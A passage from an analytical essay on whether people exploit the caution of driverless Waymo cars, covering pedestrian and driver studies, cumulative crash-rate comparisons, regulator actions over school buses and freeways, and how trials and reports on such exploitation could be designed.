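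The prediction holds only if pedestrians can recognise a driverless car, as The Drive noted. Today's Waymos are easy to recognise by their conspicuous sensors. The cars must also yield reliably, and they did not always do so even before Waymo made them more assertive. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in late 2024 a Washington Post journalist recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco.

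The evidence is better for drivers than for pedestrians. Alhuraish and colleagues report their own finding on cut-ins and cite two studies in which people followed automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones. They also cite a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of an automated vehicle, which the experimenters attributed to drivers exploiting its defensive driving.

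However, *In the driver's mind* (2024) points out that in this experiment and a similar one, the researchers had told participants how the automated vehicle behaved, to influence how they saw it. In studies that gave no such information, drivers treated automated and human-driven vehicles alike. People may therefore exploit a car because they know how it behaves, and seeing that it has no driver may not be enough. That fits the definition of a self-seeking partner, but it makes results depend heavily on what the experimenter says beforehand. On the road, people learn how these cars behave from their own encounters, from friends and from videos.

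In many of the incidents that reach the news, people take advantage of a driverless car's caution for reasons other than saving time. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who stood in front of a car and asked its passenger for her number. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes people climbing on stalled Waymos in San Francisco in 2025 while a crowd cheered. Yielding less often at junctions would not deter these people, and a car that pushed against someone standing in front of it could kill that person.

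The evidence so far supports a weaker version of Millard-Ball's prediction. Some people take advantage of driverless cars, but no published data show that pedestrians have severely slowed them throughout a city.

### Crash rates since Waymo became more assertive

Waymo's move towards assertive driving in 2025 is the closest thing to a field test. People had noticed the change by September. One regular passenger told Bindley that the cars used to be too slow for trips downtown, and that one had left her stuck there for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle. She said she now takes them downtown without trouble, so performance probably improved, at least for passengers. Police also stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn that September.

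Waymo publishes cumulative comparisons with human drivers in the same areas. In the table below, the figures to December 2025 come from Waymo's announcement at 170 million miles, those to March from Waymo (2026), and those to June from Waymo's public data page, which it keeps up to date.

| Driverless miles so far | Fewer crashes with serious injuries | Fewer crashes with an airbag deployed | Fewer crashes with any injury |
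|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million, to December 2025 | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 220 million, to March 2026 | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271 million, to June 2026 | 95% | 82% | 82% |

Cumulative figures change slowly because old miles stay in the total, but they do rule out a large deterioration. If the rate of injury crashes had risen by half from January 2026, the last figure would have fallen to about 79%. A rise of a fifth would have lowered it only to 81%, a change that could easily be lost in random variation. At Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, detecting the smaller rise would take roughly 640 million miles with each version of the software. The first row also includes some months of assertive driving, which makes any difference harder to detect.

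Independent researchers confirm that the cars were safe before the change. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety read reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. By that standard, driverless Waymos crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, and they ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often.

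Hesitant braking and close following would cause crashes from behind. Waymo's data to June 2026 show the same pattern, with front-to-rear crashes making up almost half of its injury crashes. That may be because the cars have avoided most other kinds. Even these crashes are 48% rarer than with human drivers, so there is little sign that exploitation has made polite cars more dangerous than human-driven ones, though it could have made them more dangerous than they would otherwise have been.

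Waymo's comparison also leaves out some relevant harm, because it uses human crash rates from surface streets only and counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Impatience with a cautious car can cause a crash like this, which the comparison would exclude.

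### What regulators have found

Regulators have found serious faults in the same period. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. On 9 November NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymos over cars that passed school buses with flashing red lights, sometimes after first stopping. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had fixed the software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

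California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had driven into a construction closure and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Days later, it recalled its software over problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

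Neither regulator blamed the assertive programming in its announcement. A car may pass a school bus because it was programmed to be more assertive, or because it misread the scene. An overall yielding rate would hide either fault, so testers should report separately on situations in which the car must always give way. An agent should never push ahead in those situations to discourage people from exploiting it.

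### Whether anyone can isolate the effect of assertiveness

Public data cannot separate the effect of assertiveness from the effects of other changes. The reporting rules changed in June 2025, and in September Waymo (2025) changed how it combined results from different cities. Waymo also began public freeway rides in November, expanded to new cities and kept updating its software. In addition, the word "assertive" covers several behaviours, from taking a turn at a stop sign to crossing a double yellow line to get around a parked truck, and only some of these discourage exploitation.

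A firm could learn more with a randomised trial, but assigning policies car by car would not be enough. If half the cars always yielded and half yielded 47% of the time, people who could not tell them apart would respond to the average, about 73%. They would then treat both groups the same way, so the trial would miss the effect of people learning each policy.

The firm should instead assign policies to whole cities or districts, far enough apart that few drivers encounter both policies. It could switch them to the new policy on random dates and compare each one with those that have not yet switched. With only a few cities, the trial could not detect small changes in crashes, but it could show whether people cut in less closely or take the car's turn less often. The firm would also have to publish the dates and the software versions so that outsiders could check the result.

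### What a report should state

Researchers already have the RAVE checklist for comparing the crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers. A report on whether people exploit an agent, and what preventing it costs, should also state the following:

- Who the partners were, how many took part and where they came from. The report should show how responses varied between people as well as the average.
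- What was at stake for each side, including whether anyone faced real danger and who received the agent's earnings.
- How many encounters each person had, over what period, and whether behaviour had settled by the end. Early and settled results belong in separate columns.
- What people knew. The report should quote what the researchers told them about the agent's nature, its habits and the number of encounters left.
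- Which baselines the researchers used. These should include human partners and an agent that always yields, under the same conditions and the same rules for counting harm.
- Who gained and who lost. The report should give separate results for the agent's owner, people who pushed, people who had always yielded, and bystanders such as the driver in the next lane.
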